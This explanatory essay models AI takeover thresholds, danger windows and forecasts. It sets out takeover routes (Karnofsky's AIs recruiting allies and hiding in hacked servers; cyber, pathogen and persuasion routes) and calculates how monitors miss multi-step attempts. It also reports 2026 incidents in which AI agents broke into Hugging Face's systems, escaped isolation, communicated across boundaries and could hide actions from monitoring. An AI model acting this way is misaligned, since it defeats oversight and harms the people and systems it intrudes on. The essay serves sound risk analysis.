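# Rising takeover thresholds and the timing of danger windows in AI forecasts

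## What a takeover threshold is, and how a fixed one gives a date

A takeover threshold is the lowest capability at which a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) would have a serious chance of taking over the world, given the defences that exist at the time. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and a takeover happens when one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the world against the will of humanity. Many forecasters treat the threshold as fixed, estimate when AI will reach it, and give that year as the start of the danger. But governments, companies and ordinary people are also adopting AI, which can make the world harder to overpower or, in some ways, easier. If this moves the threshold, the date changes, and the period of danger can also end.

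Researchers often speak instead of "loss of control", a broader term. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that most people who use the term have takeover by capable, misaligned systems in mind, but humans could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted enough of what they depend on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine the safeguards around them, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. A takeover threshold concerns the active kind.

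Banknote forgery has a similar threshold, which is the quality of printer just good enough to make a note that a shopkeeper will accept. The best printer on sale is the frontier. While it falls short of the threshold there is a margin, and the shopkeeper is safe. Printers improve, and eventually an office machine can print a passable note and the margin is gone. But the central bank can buy better printing machinery too, and it raises the threshold by adding foil strips and clear windows to its notes. The new notes take a few years to design and a few more to replace the old ones in people's wallets. This delay is the lag, and it leaves a danger window that opens when printers become good enough to forge the notes in circulation and closes when the new notes have spread. The threshold can also fall. If shops replace their cashiers with ticket machines that check notes less carefully, a worse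 printer will do.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. The margin is how far the takeover threshold lies above the frontier. The lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and defenders putting it to use. For example, it could be the time between the first AI that can find serious flaws in software and the day when hospitals and power companies have used such an AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. A danger window is a period when the capability of a misaligned AI exceeds the threshold.

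*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a similar quantity, the "capability-control gap", as the consequential capabilities of AI systems at a given time minus the capacity to control them. Its sign is the reverse of the margin's, so a larger gap is worse. According to the paper, a widening gap does not by itself establish catastrophe, and the formula gives neither a universal safety threshold nor a probability. The same is true of the margin. Capability is not one number, and nobody has measured how much of it a takeover needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several abilities that would matter in combination, including persuasion and situational awareness (an AI's ability to access and use information about itself and its surroundings), and an AI could be strong in one and weak in another.

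### From a trend to a date

A forecaster with a fixed threshold starts with a measure of AI capability that has several years of data. A popular choice is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes about half the time. The forecaster extends the past trend and judges the level at which a takeover becomes feasible. The forecast date is when the trend reaches that level.

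If the time horizon today is H and it doubles every D months, it reaches a level L after

D × log₂(L ÷ H) months.

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 16 hours and doubles every four months, and that the forecaster thinks a takeover is feasible once AI can complete projects that would take a person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. The horizon must then grow 125-fold, which takes about seven doublings, or 28 months. Setting the level at three years of work instead of one raises the wait only to about 34 months, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the level. The pace of the trend matters more here. At seven months per doubling, the one-year level is 49 months away.

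Nobody knows D or L exactly, so a careful forecaster puts a range on each and gets a spread of dates with a median. The spread gives the chance of reaching the threshold by a certain year. To get the chance of a takeover, the forecaster multiplies that by the chance that the AI is misaligned, and again by the chance that it tries to take over and succeeds. For example, an even chance of reaching the threshold by 2029, a one in five chance of misalignment and a one in two chance of a successful attempt give 5%. Some forecasters prefer a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Under a fixed threshold, the hazard rate is close to zero before the crossing and stays elevated afterwards, because frontier capability does not fall. The danger window therefore stays open unless developers learn to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they intend.

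Forecasters regularly use this method for milestones short of takeover. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's following update explains that METR's time horizon helps to set how capable such a system has to be. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in the same revision the required time horizon fell from three years to one. By the formula above, with a doubling time of four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group's model is more elaborate than a straight extrapolation, so the true contribution may differ, but the example shows how much a forecast can depend on a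 judgement about the required level.

Forecasts often date a capability, such as an automated coder, without modeling the step from there to a takeover. The AI Futures Project's revision of December 2025 put superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, at 2034. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the revision gave no date for AI domination of humankind, although the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, had depicted it. Probability estimates can have the same gap. The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction testable by defining what would count as powerful AI, then put the chance at around 6% at the time of the post. This is the probability of a capability, so a reader who wants the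 probability of a takeover must also estimate how likely that capability is to lead to one.

In the formula, the outside world appears only in the threshold L, which stays fixed while the trend changes over time. This does little harm for a milestone like the automated coder, because the comparison is with human engineers, whose unaided abilities barely change from one year to the next. But the capability an AI needs for takeover depends on how strong the human side is. A forecaster who sets L by picturing an AI of 2029 against the software, police forces, armies and habits of 2026 has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that nobody on the human side will use anything invented in between.

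### Karnofsky's count of copies

One possible value for L is human level, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 is already enough for a takeover. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed only an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and then worked out how many copies of it there would be. Other writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than people that could hack any system, manipulate anyone and invent overpowering weapons, a case Karnofsky thought persuasive but unnecessary.

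Karnofsky's numbers come from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which she discussed on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. The report gives a method for estimating how much computing power it would take to train, and to run, an AI that transforms the world economy. Karnofsky supposed that such an AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer), and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Training would then take as much computation as running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. So whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed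 forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The total depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs, and Karnofsky assumes a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her central estimate and changing nothing else reduces the total from hundreds of millions to about 30 million, which is still some ten times the US armed forces but well under 1% of the world's workers. Karnofsky replies that Cotra's central estimates, taken together, would strengthen his point while pushing the date further off. He also regards the initial population as a starting point, because the copies can earn money to rent more hardware and can research ways to run more copies on the hardware they have, which could bring the number into the billions.

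Karnofsky then sketches how such a population might win. The obvious defence is to unplug the servers, so the AIs would first need property that humans will not shut down. They might recruit human allies by persuasion, threats or real promises, and have them rent servers and buy land. They might also exploit security holes in a company's computers and use the machines for their own purposes while convincing its managers that work was normal. With an "AI headquarters" in place, they could build up money and equipment until open conflict favoured them. Karnofsky also considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a small share of its computers. He describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single escaped AI could copy itself onto the vast idle computing power.

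Karnofsky expects people to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps putting it in charge of robots and weapons. But he asks readers to assume from the outset that humans consistently build AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. Under that premise, every AI that people adopt, including any they adopt for protection, is on the opposing side, so adoption can only lower the threshold. To the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will hold each other in check, he replies that if the AIs share goals against humans and cooperate, what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

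That reply is right given the premise, but the argument depends almost entirely on that premise. If the AIs that banks, armies and software firms have adopted mostly do what their users want, the 300 million copies face other AIs as well as people, and their prospects depend on how good and how numerous the defenders' AIs are. The post also assumes AI from 2036 but relies on the computer security of 2022, when it was written. A footnote mentions the many holes in "today's cybersecurity", and Karnofsky thinks a single AI is likely to escape, given the state of security at the time.

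None of this refutes his claim that a human-level population of AIs could win if it tried. He explicitly left for other posts the question of whether AIs would try. He assumed the year 2036 and did not estimate the probability of a takeover. A forecaster goes wrong by using his conclusion as the value of L and deriving a date from it.

Newer versions of the argument have the same form. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that computing clusters will be large enough by about 2027. At those speeds a million instances do the work of 10 to 100 million people, so his estimate is close to Karnofsky's but comes nine years sooner. Fortune (2026) quotes his conclusion that such a "country" of AIs, if it chose to, would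 have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". Amodei adds that the instances may have to wait on the physical world and on the software they interact with, a caveat that applies to both versions. A hundred million researchers can produce designs quickly, but factories, clinical trials and shipments don't speed up as much, which leaves defenders more time than the head count suggests.

### What makes an AI "takeover-capable"

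Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has used a definition that includes an explicit assumption about defences. Under this definition, an AI is takeover-capable if it would have a better than one-in-four chance of bringing about a takeover in a world where no other actor had access to powerful AI. This includes indirect routes, such as escaping and building a stronger AI under its own control that then takes over, helping its developers seize power, or joining forces with a rival of the United States.

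The condition about other actors is the purest case of a fixed world. It assumes that the defenders have no AI at all. This is attractive because whether the AI could take over then depends on the AI alone, and a forecaster can try to place it on a trend line without also forecasting what everyone else will have.

One critic replied that, because of the clause, the definition would mostly measure the value of a monopoly, and the capability of any particular system would hardly matter. Suppose a leading AI company or a hostile state were guaranteed that nobody else would ever have powerful AI. It could take its time improving its systems without competition and end up with an enormous advantage over the rest of the world. If it wanted to take over, a more than 25% chance of succeeding looks reasonable, even if it started with today's AI. On that reading, today's AI might already meet the definition.

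The critic proposed two other tests, each comparing a pair of futures. The first is about theft. In one future, AI developers immediately gain security good enough to protect all their later models. In the other, thieves steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the current models just before the developers gain the same security. If takeover is at least twice as likely in the second future, AI has reached the point where its theft is catastrophic. The second test is about deployment. Developers start correctly judging which models are too dangerous to deploy either immediately or six months later, and the test is whether the delay at least doubles the risk. Both tests assume good behaviour later on because they would otherwise miss a real danger. If thieves were going to steal next year's models anyway, for example, a theft this month would change little.

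Greenblatt conceded that his own notion was awkward to reason about, but said he had considered alternatives of this kind and found them worse. Each is harder to apply than placing one system on one scale, because the forecaster must estimate takeover risk in two imaginary histories and then divide one estimate by the other. A smaller change would be to require that the AI itself have a better than 25% chance of ending up in power, with whatever human help it can get. That would plainly exclude the systems of the time, but it would also exclude an AI that hands control of the world to its developers, which Greenblatt wanted to include.

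Greenblatt then proposed a different definition, under which an AI is takeover-capable when plausible interventions on known human institutions, made within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. One way to meet this condition is for the AI to be able to take over by itself, in a way that outside pressure on its developer would not stop. A rogue copy running inside an AI company does not qualify if forcing the company to improve its security would defeat it. The other way is for a group of people to be able to use the AI to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention. The critic asked what plausible intervention could keep a determined state like China from building powerful AI in the long run, with its own supply chains and underground data centres. Greenblatt answered that a delay counts as success. He was trying to mark the moment when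 aggressive intervention by many parties might still come too late.

The threshold is now defined against real institutions instead of an imaginary world without rival AI, so whether a system qualifies depends on how quickly governments and companies can act. The threshold would be higher if a state could find and switch off a rogue data centre within days, and lower if its ministries could no longer function without the AI. A capability trend alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a system qualifies.

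### Too late, and how far away

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, by Kokotajlo, also deals with interventions that come too late. People planning careers in AI safety ask when takeover will happen, because work that takes effect after that date is wasted. Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That point may come years before AI visibly rules anything and before landmarks such as the deployment of a superhuman AI.

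Kokotajlo gives three ways people might lose the chance to prevent an AI takeover before it happens. First, a developer may have a superhuman AI safely contained that nobody knows how to align, while rivals are about to build and release their own and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might take years even though its outcome was settled at that moment. Second, weak, narrow AIs may have spread through the economy and be earning so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. Third, AI may not be very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about existential risks in general, that the time when people can still act matters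 more than the time of the event.

This is a more basic problem for the fixed-threshold method than disagreement over the value of L. In the persuasion case, people lose the chance to act while the frontier is still far below the takeover threshold, so a forecast with exactly the right threshold could still give a date that is useless for planning. Conversely, a danger window might open and close without any takeover, leaving people with as much say over the future as before. The point of no return is also hard to forecast, because no trend line leads to it and "significantly" can mean many things. Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

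In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) argues that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. She gives three milestones that can apply to any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least some output without people. Farming has not reached it, because if every human stopped farm work, the tractors would stand still and everyone would starve. A sector reaches parity when removing the machines would slow it down more than removing the humans. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would speed it up, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer.

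Cotra thinks adequacy in AI research will probably come in the next couple of years, and she would not be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years and supremacy less than one more. Read as two, four and five years from now, these guesses support her point. A forecaster who says "AI will automate AI research" would have a median twice as long if they meant parity rather than adequacy, and two and a half times as long if they meant supremacy. Tripling the required level in the earlier illustration moved the date by only six months in 28, but that changed a quantity along one scale, whereas Cotra's milestones differ in kind.

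Adding the median delay between two milestones to the median date of the first also may not give the median date of the second. Greenblatt told Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031 and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033. Yet he expects the later milestone within about a year of research being automated. He remarked that the difference between the medians is larger than the median delay. Suppose there are five equally likely futures, in which automated research arrives in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2034 and 2040. The next milestone follows four years later in the 2029 future and one year later in the others. The median delay is one year, but the median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, because the 2029 future has moved from the early half of the list into the middle. A forecaster who estimated a takeover date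 by adding a typical delay to a published median for an earlier milestone would be a year too early in this example.

There is no agreement on which milestone on Cotra's ladder would be enough for takeover. Karnofsky thinks large numbers of AIs at the level of human remote workers would suffice, which puts the threshold somewhere near parity. Another candidate is the milestone that Cotra (2026) favors in *Self-sufficient AI*, a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. This could plausibly happen within five to ten years. An AI that still needs people to run the power stations has a reason not to get rid of them, but Karnofsky's AIs might use human allies and threats to take control well before they could do without people.

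Cotra names supremacy in AI production, the whole chain of mines, chip factories and power plants that AI runs on, as a point by which takeover would certainly be possible. By then, she writes, AI systems that wanted to seize the world could do so with hardly any effort, partly because every country would rely wholly on an automated military. The human army that a fixed-threshold forecast assumes would no longer exist.

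## What raises the threshold and what lowers it

Automated militaries of the kind Cotra describes would lower the takeover threshold, but AI adoption can also raise it. Defenders can use AI to repair software and watch for attacks, rival AIs may restrain each other, and companies and governments can change their habits after something goes wrong.

### Repairing software

Much of the world runs on software with flaws that nobody has found yet. An AI that can find these flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps the software's owners repair the flaws. To do so, the owners need a capable AI with access to the source code, engineers to check its repairs, and users who install the new version. If the repairs are made and installed, weaker AIs that could have broken in before no longer can.

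OpenAI reported an example in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool used by popular web software, and would have let an attacker run their own code on an affected machine by sending it malicious data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it created a security hole, but they had not released a new version, so the fix didn't reach ordinary users for about seven months.

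Suppose a defender's AI finds 90% of the flaws an attacker could use, and the repairs reach 80% of the machines. That closes 72% of the openings and leaves 28%. If a better AI finds 99% of the flaws, about 21% of the openings remain. If the original AI's repairs reach 95% of the machines instead, 14.5% remain. In this example, installing repairs on more machines helps more than improving the AI, but an intruder may need only one of the remaining openings. Repairing software also doesn't stop an AI from persuading an administrator to hand over a password.

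### Noticing an attack and stopping it

If an intruder gets in, defenders can still notice and cut it off. This requires records of what AI systems are doing, monitors that read the records, and people with the authority to shut a system down. Suppose a takeover attempt takes 100 separate actions, and a monitor has a 2% chance of noticing each one. The chance that all 100 go unnoticed is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An AI skilled enough to do the same thing in 20 actions would have about a 67% chance of going unnoticed. The monitor raises the threshold because success now takes a more efficient or stealthier AI.

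This assumes that the monitor gets a fresh chance to catch each action, which is false if some actions go unmonitored. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, one could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. If a similar weakness hid 80 of the 100 actions in the example, the clumsier AI would also have a 67% chance. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

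OpenAI's own tests were somewhat more reassuring. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company found no way for its agents to get online that was both trivial for them and invisible to its monitoring. This doesn't rule out undetected routes that take more skill.

People also have far more to read than they have time for. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the output of the agents they used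 was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A monitor that has to stop an attack in progress has less time than these researchers, who were studying one that had already happened.

### Rivals of comparable power

Greenblatt's first definition of a takeover-capable AI assumed that nobody else had powerful AI. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects many others to have it, and he thinks a takeover is unlikely in that world. In an April 2024 entry in his running thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), he wrote that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with goals of their own to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who might become smarter than everyone else but would still mostly work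 within existing institutions.

In an outline of a longer critique, Barnett argued that wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few hold a great deal and most hold little. But a single holder seems rarely to have more than 80% of the total. If power among AIs follows the same pattern, the strongest AI has to overcome the other AIs as well as the humans, so the threshold is much higher than if it faced humans alone.

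Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at maybe 10%, and thought it might be significantly more likely in the very long run. He did not go lower because revolutions do happen. Spread evenly, 10% over 50 years is a risk of about 0.2% a year. Several critics asked whether he meant calendar years, since AIs that think and act much faster than people could fit thousands of years of history into 50. If that period held ten times as many upheavals, each as risky as before, the 10% would become about 65%. Barnett replied that, as far as he remembered, wars had not become more frequent as economic growth sped up. A critic answered that past growth never made anyone think ten times faster, so the record of past wars is weak evidence.

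The 80% figure also depends on what counts as one holder. A business counts as one because its employees work towards common ends, and the copies of an AI model might do the same. If three models do 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's AI work, no single copy has a noticeable share, but the largest model has half, and an alliance with the second or third would bring it to 80% or 70%. Barnett replies that companies will adjust their copies differently, that each copy may care about its own fate, and that he has seen no strong argument that copies will unite automatically. Agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach, but only on one task, which is much less than sharing a long-term goal.

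Models with different goals might collude too. Barnett expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, so that people would see power concentrating and could pull back. Critics replied that AIs might be able to make agreements they cannot break, in which case many AIs would amount to one, and that people might see the harm and do little about it, as with climate change and ransomware. One engineer suggested making collusion technically impossible by stopping AIs from sending each other messages. That looks harder since OpenAI's tests, in which agents "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries", according to the company as quoted by Asianet Newsable.

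AIs may not need to collude to take control away from people. One critic pointed out that Spain conquered much of the New World while quarrelling with England, and AIs could likewise compete with each other while taking control. Barnett thinks colonial conquest is a poor comparison because it set separate societies with separate laws against each other, whereas AIs will inherit human institutions. Another critic proposed comparing species, one of which holds nearly all the power. The conclusion depends heavily on the comparison, and wealth statistics do not show which one to use.

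Barnett's argument also needs some of the rival AIs to side with humans. Suppose five major AI systems each have a 20% chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five are misaligned is about 0.03%. If the companies use similar training methods and the same mistake misaligns every system, it is 20%. Barnett thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy, since people could check the work of an AI slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to help align the next. Greenblatt objected that by this reasoning GPT-2 could oversee the much stronger GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. As he recalled, an experiment on this kind of chain found that it helped only with chess puzzles.

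Finally, the rivals might not be comparable in power for long. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. He inferred that a power 30 years ahead of the rest could have taken over the world. If AI speeds up history 10 to 100 times, a lead of four months to three years would be enough. Kokotajlo later added a note that the original argument contained a big mistake, so it carries little weight by itself. The research organisation RAND has since modelled how feedback between AI capability, its use in the economy and reinvestment could make an early lead permanent. Both works are about competing countries or blocs, so the same reasoning would apply to a single AI only if it controlled the leading bloc's resources.

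Rivalry probably raises the threshold as long as several systems stay close in strength and at least one of the strong ones does what its users want. Evidence about how wealth is distributed slightly supports the first condition but is irrelevant to the second.

### Learning from incidents

Barnett also makes an argument that does not depend on rivalry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that there is a wide range between an agent with no power and one that can take over the world. They place Microsoft in the middle of that range, since nobody could easily shut it off and it could not easily conquer everyone. They expect AIs to spend time there too, while people can still see problems and correct them.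 They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed what went wrong and fixed it.

Events between July and September 2026 were an unplanned test of this idea. AI agents OpenAI was testing or training entered systems without permission, including Hugging Face's. In August the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which covers tighter security for its research environments, wider monitoring of its models' chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces as it works) and more alignment research. In September a research model still got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, barred internet access and set its own agents to look for ways out. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause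 began. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The company responded quickly, but its August measures did not prevent the September incident. Agents available at the time tested the September repairs. A stronger model may find routes those agents missed, so the repairs have to continue as models improve.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools,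 and can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four pilot assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. But according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property and will choose which staff Apollo speaks to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but judged that the programme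 falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

These details matter for the threshold because an outside evaluator is useful mainly for finding faults the company has overlooked, and is less likely to find them if the company decides where to look. Neither programme has been running long enough to show how much difference this makes.

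Governments are reacting as well. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit within four months of the breach fits Barnett's 2024 prediction that society's default response to AI would be strong. He based it on the history of other technologies, and found it hard to name one that society clearly regulates too little. Greenblatt replied by naming synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous to study them. If he is right, governments could react firmly to AI agents that break into computers and still leave another route to takeover open.

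### The weakest route

An AI that wants to take over needs only one route that works. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the capabilities that each route requires, the takeover threshold is the smallest of them:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

Suppose an AI could take over by seizing computer systems, by threatening people with an engineered pathogen, or by persuading them to hand over power. On an invented scale, frontier AI capability is 100 and rises by 10 points a year. Defenders have enough money and staff to add 45 points of protection in total, which they can divide among the three routes as they like.

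| Route | Capability needed today | All 45 points spent on computer security | The 45 points spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | 130 | 175 | 155 |
| Engineered pathogen | 140 | 140 | 155 |
| Persuasion | 150 | 150 | 155 |
| **Threshold** | **130** | **140** | **155** |
| **Years until the frontier reaches it** | **3** | **4** | **5.5** |

Putting all the effort into computer security makes that route 45 points harder but raises the threshold by only 10 points, because the AI switches to the pathogen and the last 35 points have no effect. Spreading the same effort across the routes raises the threshold by 25 points. In practice, nobody can move protection freely between routes, since a security engineer can't do much about a pathogen, and nobody knows the numbers in the first column. Still, a forecaster can't infer much about the date of a takeover from an estimate of how fast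 cyber defence is improving without also knowing what is happening on the other routes.

The rule has some complications. A combination of two routes may need less capability than either route alone, so a forecaster has to count it as a separate route. For example, an AI might break into a laboratory's computers to get help with a pathogen. Several routes that are each too unlikely to matter can also add up. Three independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one succeeds, although a failed attempt would usually alert the defenders before the next. Finally, a route counts only if it gives the AI lasting control. Releasing a deadly pathogen would not do that while the AI still depended on people, though threatening to release one might.

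Some defences work against several routes at once. Quickly finding and switching off a rogue data centre helps against both an AI that is stealing money and one that is designing a pathogen. In the example, a defence that added 15 points to every route would raise the threshold by 15, while one that added 45 points to only the best-defended route would leave it unchanged.

### How adoption lowers the threshold

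When a company gives an AI agent passwords, a budget and permission to change its software, the agent no longer has to steal them. In the monitoring example, an AI that needed 100 actions to get control of a system had a 13% chance of escaping notice. If the company has already given it the access that the first 80 actions would have obtained, the same AI needs only the last 20, and its chance of escaping the same monitor is 67%.

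Dependence on AI can lower the threshold by making people hesitate to switch it off. A hospital that uses AI only to draft letters can switch it off the same afternoon. If the AI schedules the operations, orders the drugs and reads the scans, and the staff who used to do this have left, patients could die if it is switched off, so the managers will want to be very sure before they try. An AI could exploit that hesitation. Barnett and colleagues use Microsoft to show that powerful agents need not be able to take over the world, but Microsoft would also be hard to shut off because so many people rely on it.

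Widespread use of the same product adds a further weakness. One flaw in Brotli exposed several popular web programs that use it. If most banks and ministries ran on the same AI model and that model was misaligned, it would be inside all of them.

Defensive AIs need access to the systems they protect. An AI that repairs a hospital's software, for example, has to be able to read and change it. Suppose that, in the three-route example, spreading such AIs through society raises the threshold by 25 points if they are aligned and lowers it by 60 if they are misaligned, because of the access they have been given. With a 20% chance of misalignment, the average change is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 60, a rise of 8 points. But if the AIs are misaligned, the threshold falls from 130 to 70, well below the frontier at 100, and a danger window opens immediately. Without the defensive AIs, there would have been three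 safe years. Deploying them can therefore raise the threshold on average while increasing the risk in the near term.

There are few measurements of whether adoption has so far raised or lowered the threshold. There is evidence of agents both helping defenders (the Brotli flaw) and causing trouble (the notices to more than 100 organisations). Both examples come from one company, and neither includes a count of the attacks that repairs have prevented or of the permissions that businesses have handed to AI. Some useful figures would be easy to collect. A power company could switch off its AI for a day each year and record how much of its work carried on. If that share fell from one year to the next, the company's dependence on AI would be growing, whatever was happening to its software security.

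## Dates, windows and total risk when the threshold moves

Nobody has measured how far AI adoption raises or lowers the takeover threshold, but a forecaster can still work out how each possible answer would affect the date. A simple model with illustrative numbers is enough.

Let A(t) be the capability of the frontier t years from now, counted in doublings from today's level. The frontier gains g = 3 doublings a year, so A(t) = 3t. That is one doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's time horizon. The takeover threshold, on the same scale, is

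B(t) = m + s × A(t − L).

Here s is the share of frontier progress that reaches defenders, and L is the lag in years. If s is 0.5 and the frontier gains three doublings, the threshold rises by one and a half doublings L years later. The margin m is what the margin would be if defenders already made full use of today's AI. It is 12 doublings, a factor of 4,096, which would take a time horizon from 16 hours to about 33 years of one person's work. With a lag of one year, defenders are still using last year's AI, so the true margin today is smaller than m. It is 10.5 doublings if s is 0.5, and 9 if s is 1. A danger window is open whenever A(t) is greater than B(t).

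The threshold is fixed when s is 0. When s is 1, defenders eventually get the full benefit of frontier gains, so the AI's lead over everyone else is what matters. A commenter on *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom* takes roughly this view, writing that a rogue agent's chance of controlling the world depends mostly on its capabilities relative to other agents'.

### Crossing dates

With s = 0 the threshold stays at 12, and the frontier reaches it when 3t = 12, in year 4.

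With s = 0.5 and L = 1, the threshold is 12 + 1.5(t − 1), or 10.5 + 1.5t. The frontier rises by 3 doublings a year and the threshold by 1.5, so the margin of 10.5 shrinks by 1.5 a year and reaches zero in year 7.

With s = 1 and L = 1, the threshold is 9 + 3t, which rises as fast as the frontier, so the margin stays at 9. When s = 1, the margin under steady growth is m − g × L, so a window opens only if g × L exceeds m. At three doublings a year, the lag would have to be longer than four years. With a lag of one year, the frontier would have to gain more than 12 doublings a year.

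For any s below 1, the crossing comes at

t = (m − s × g × L) ÷ (g × (1 − s)).

With a lag of one year, this gives the following dates.

| Share of frontier progress that reaches defenders (s) | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| 0 | year 4 |
| 0.25 | year 5 |
| 0.5 | year 7 |
| 0.75 | year 13 |
| 0.9 | year 31 |
| 1 | never |

A small amount of defensive adoption hardly changes the forecast, and the date becomes very sensitive to s only when s is large. A forecaster who is unsure whether s is 0 or 0.25 has one year of uncertainty about the date, compared with 18 years for one who is unsure whether it is 0.75 or 0.9. The effect of lag also grows with s. An extra year of lag brings the crossing forward by s ÷ (1 − s) years, which is one year when s is 0.5 and three years when s is 0.75.

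Errors in measuring the frontier grow in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings, in either direction. If the error changes the margin by that much, a fixed-threshold forecast moves by about five months and a forecast with s = 0.9 by four years.

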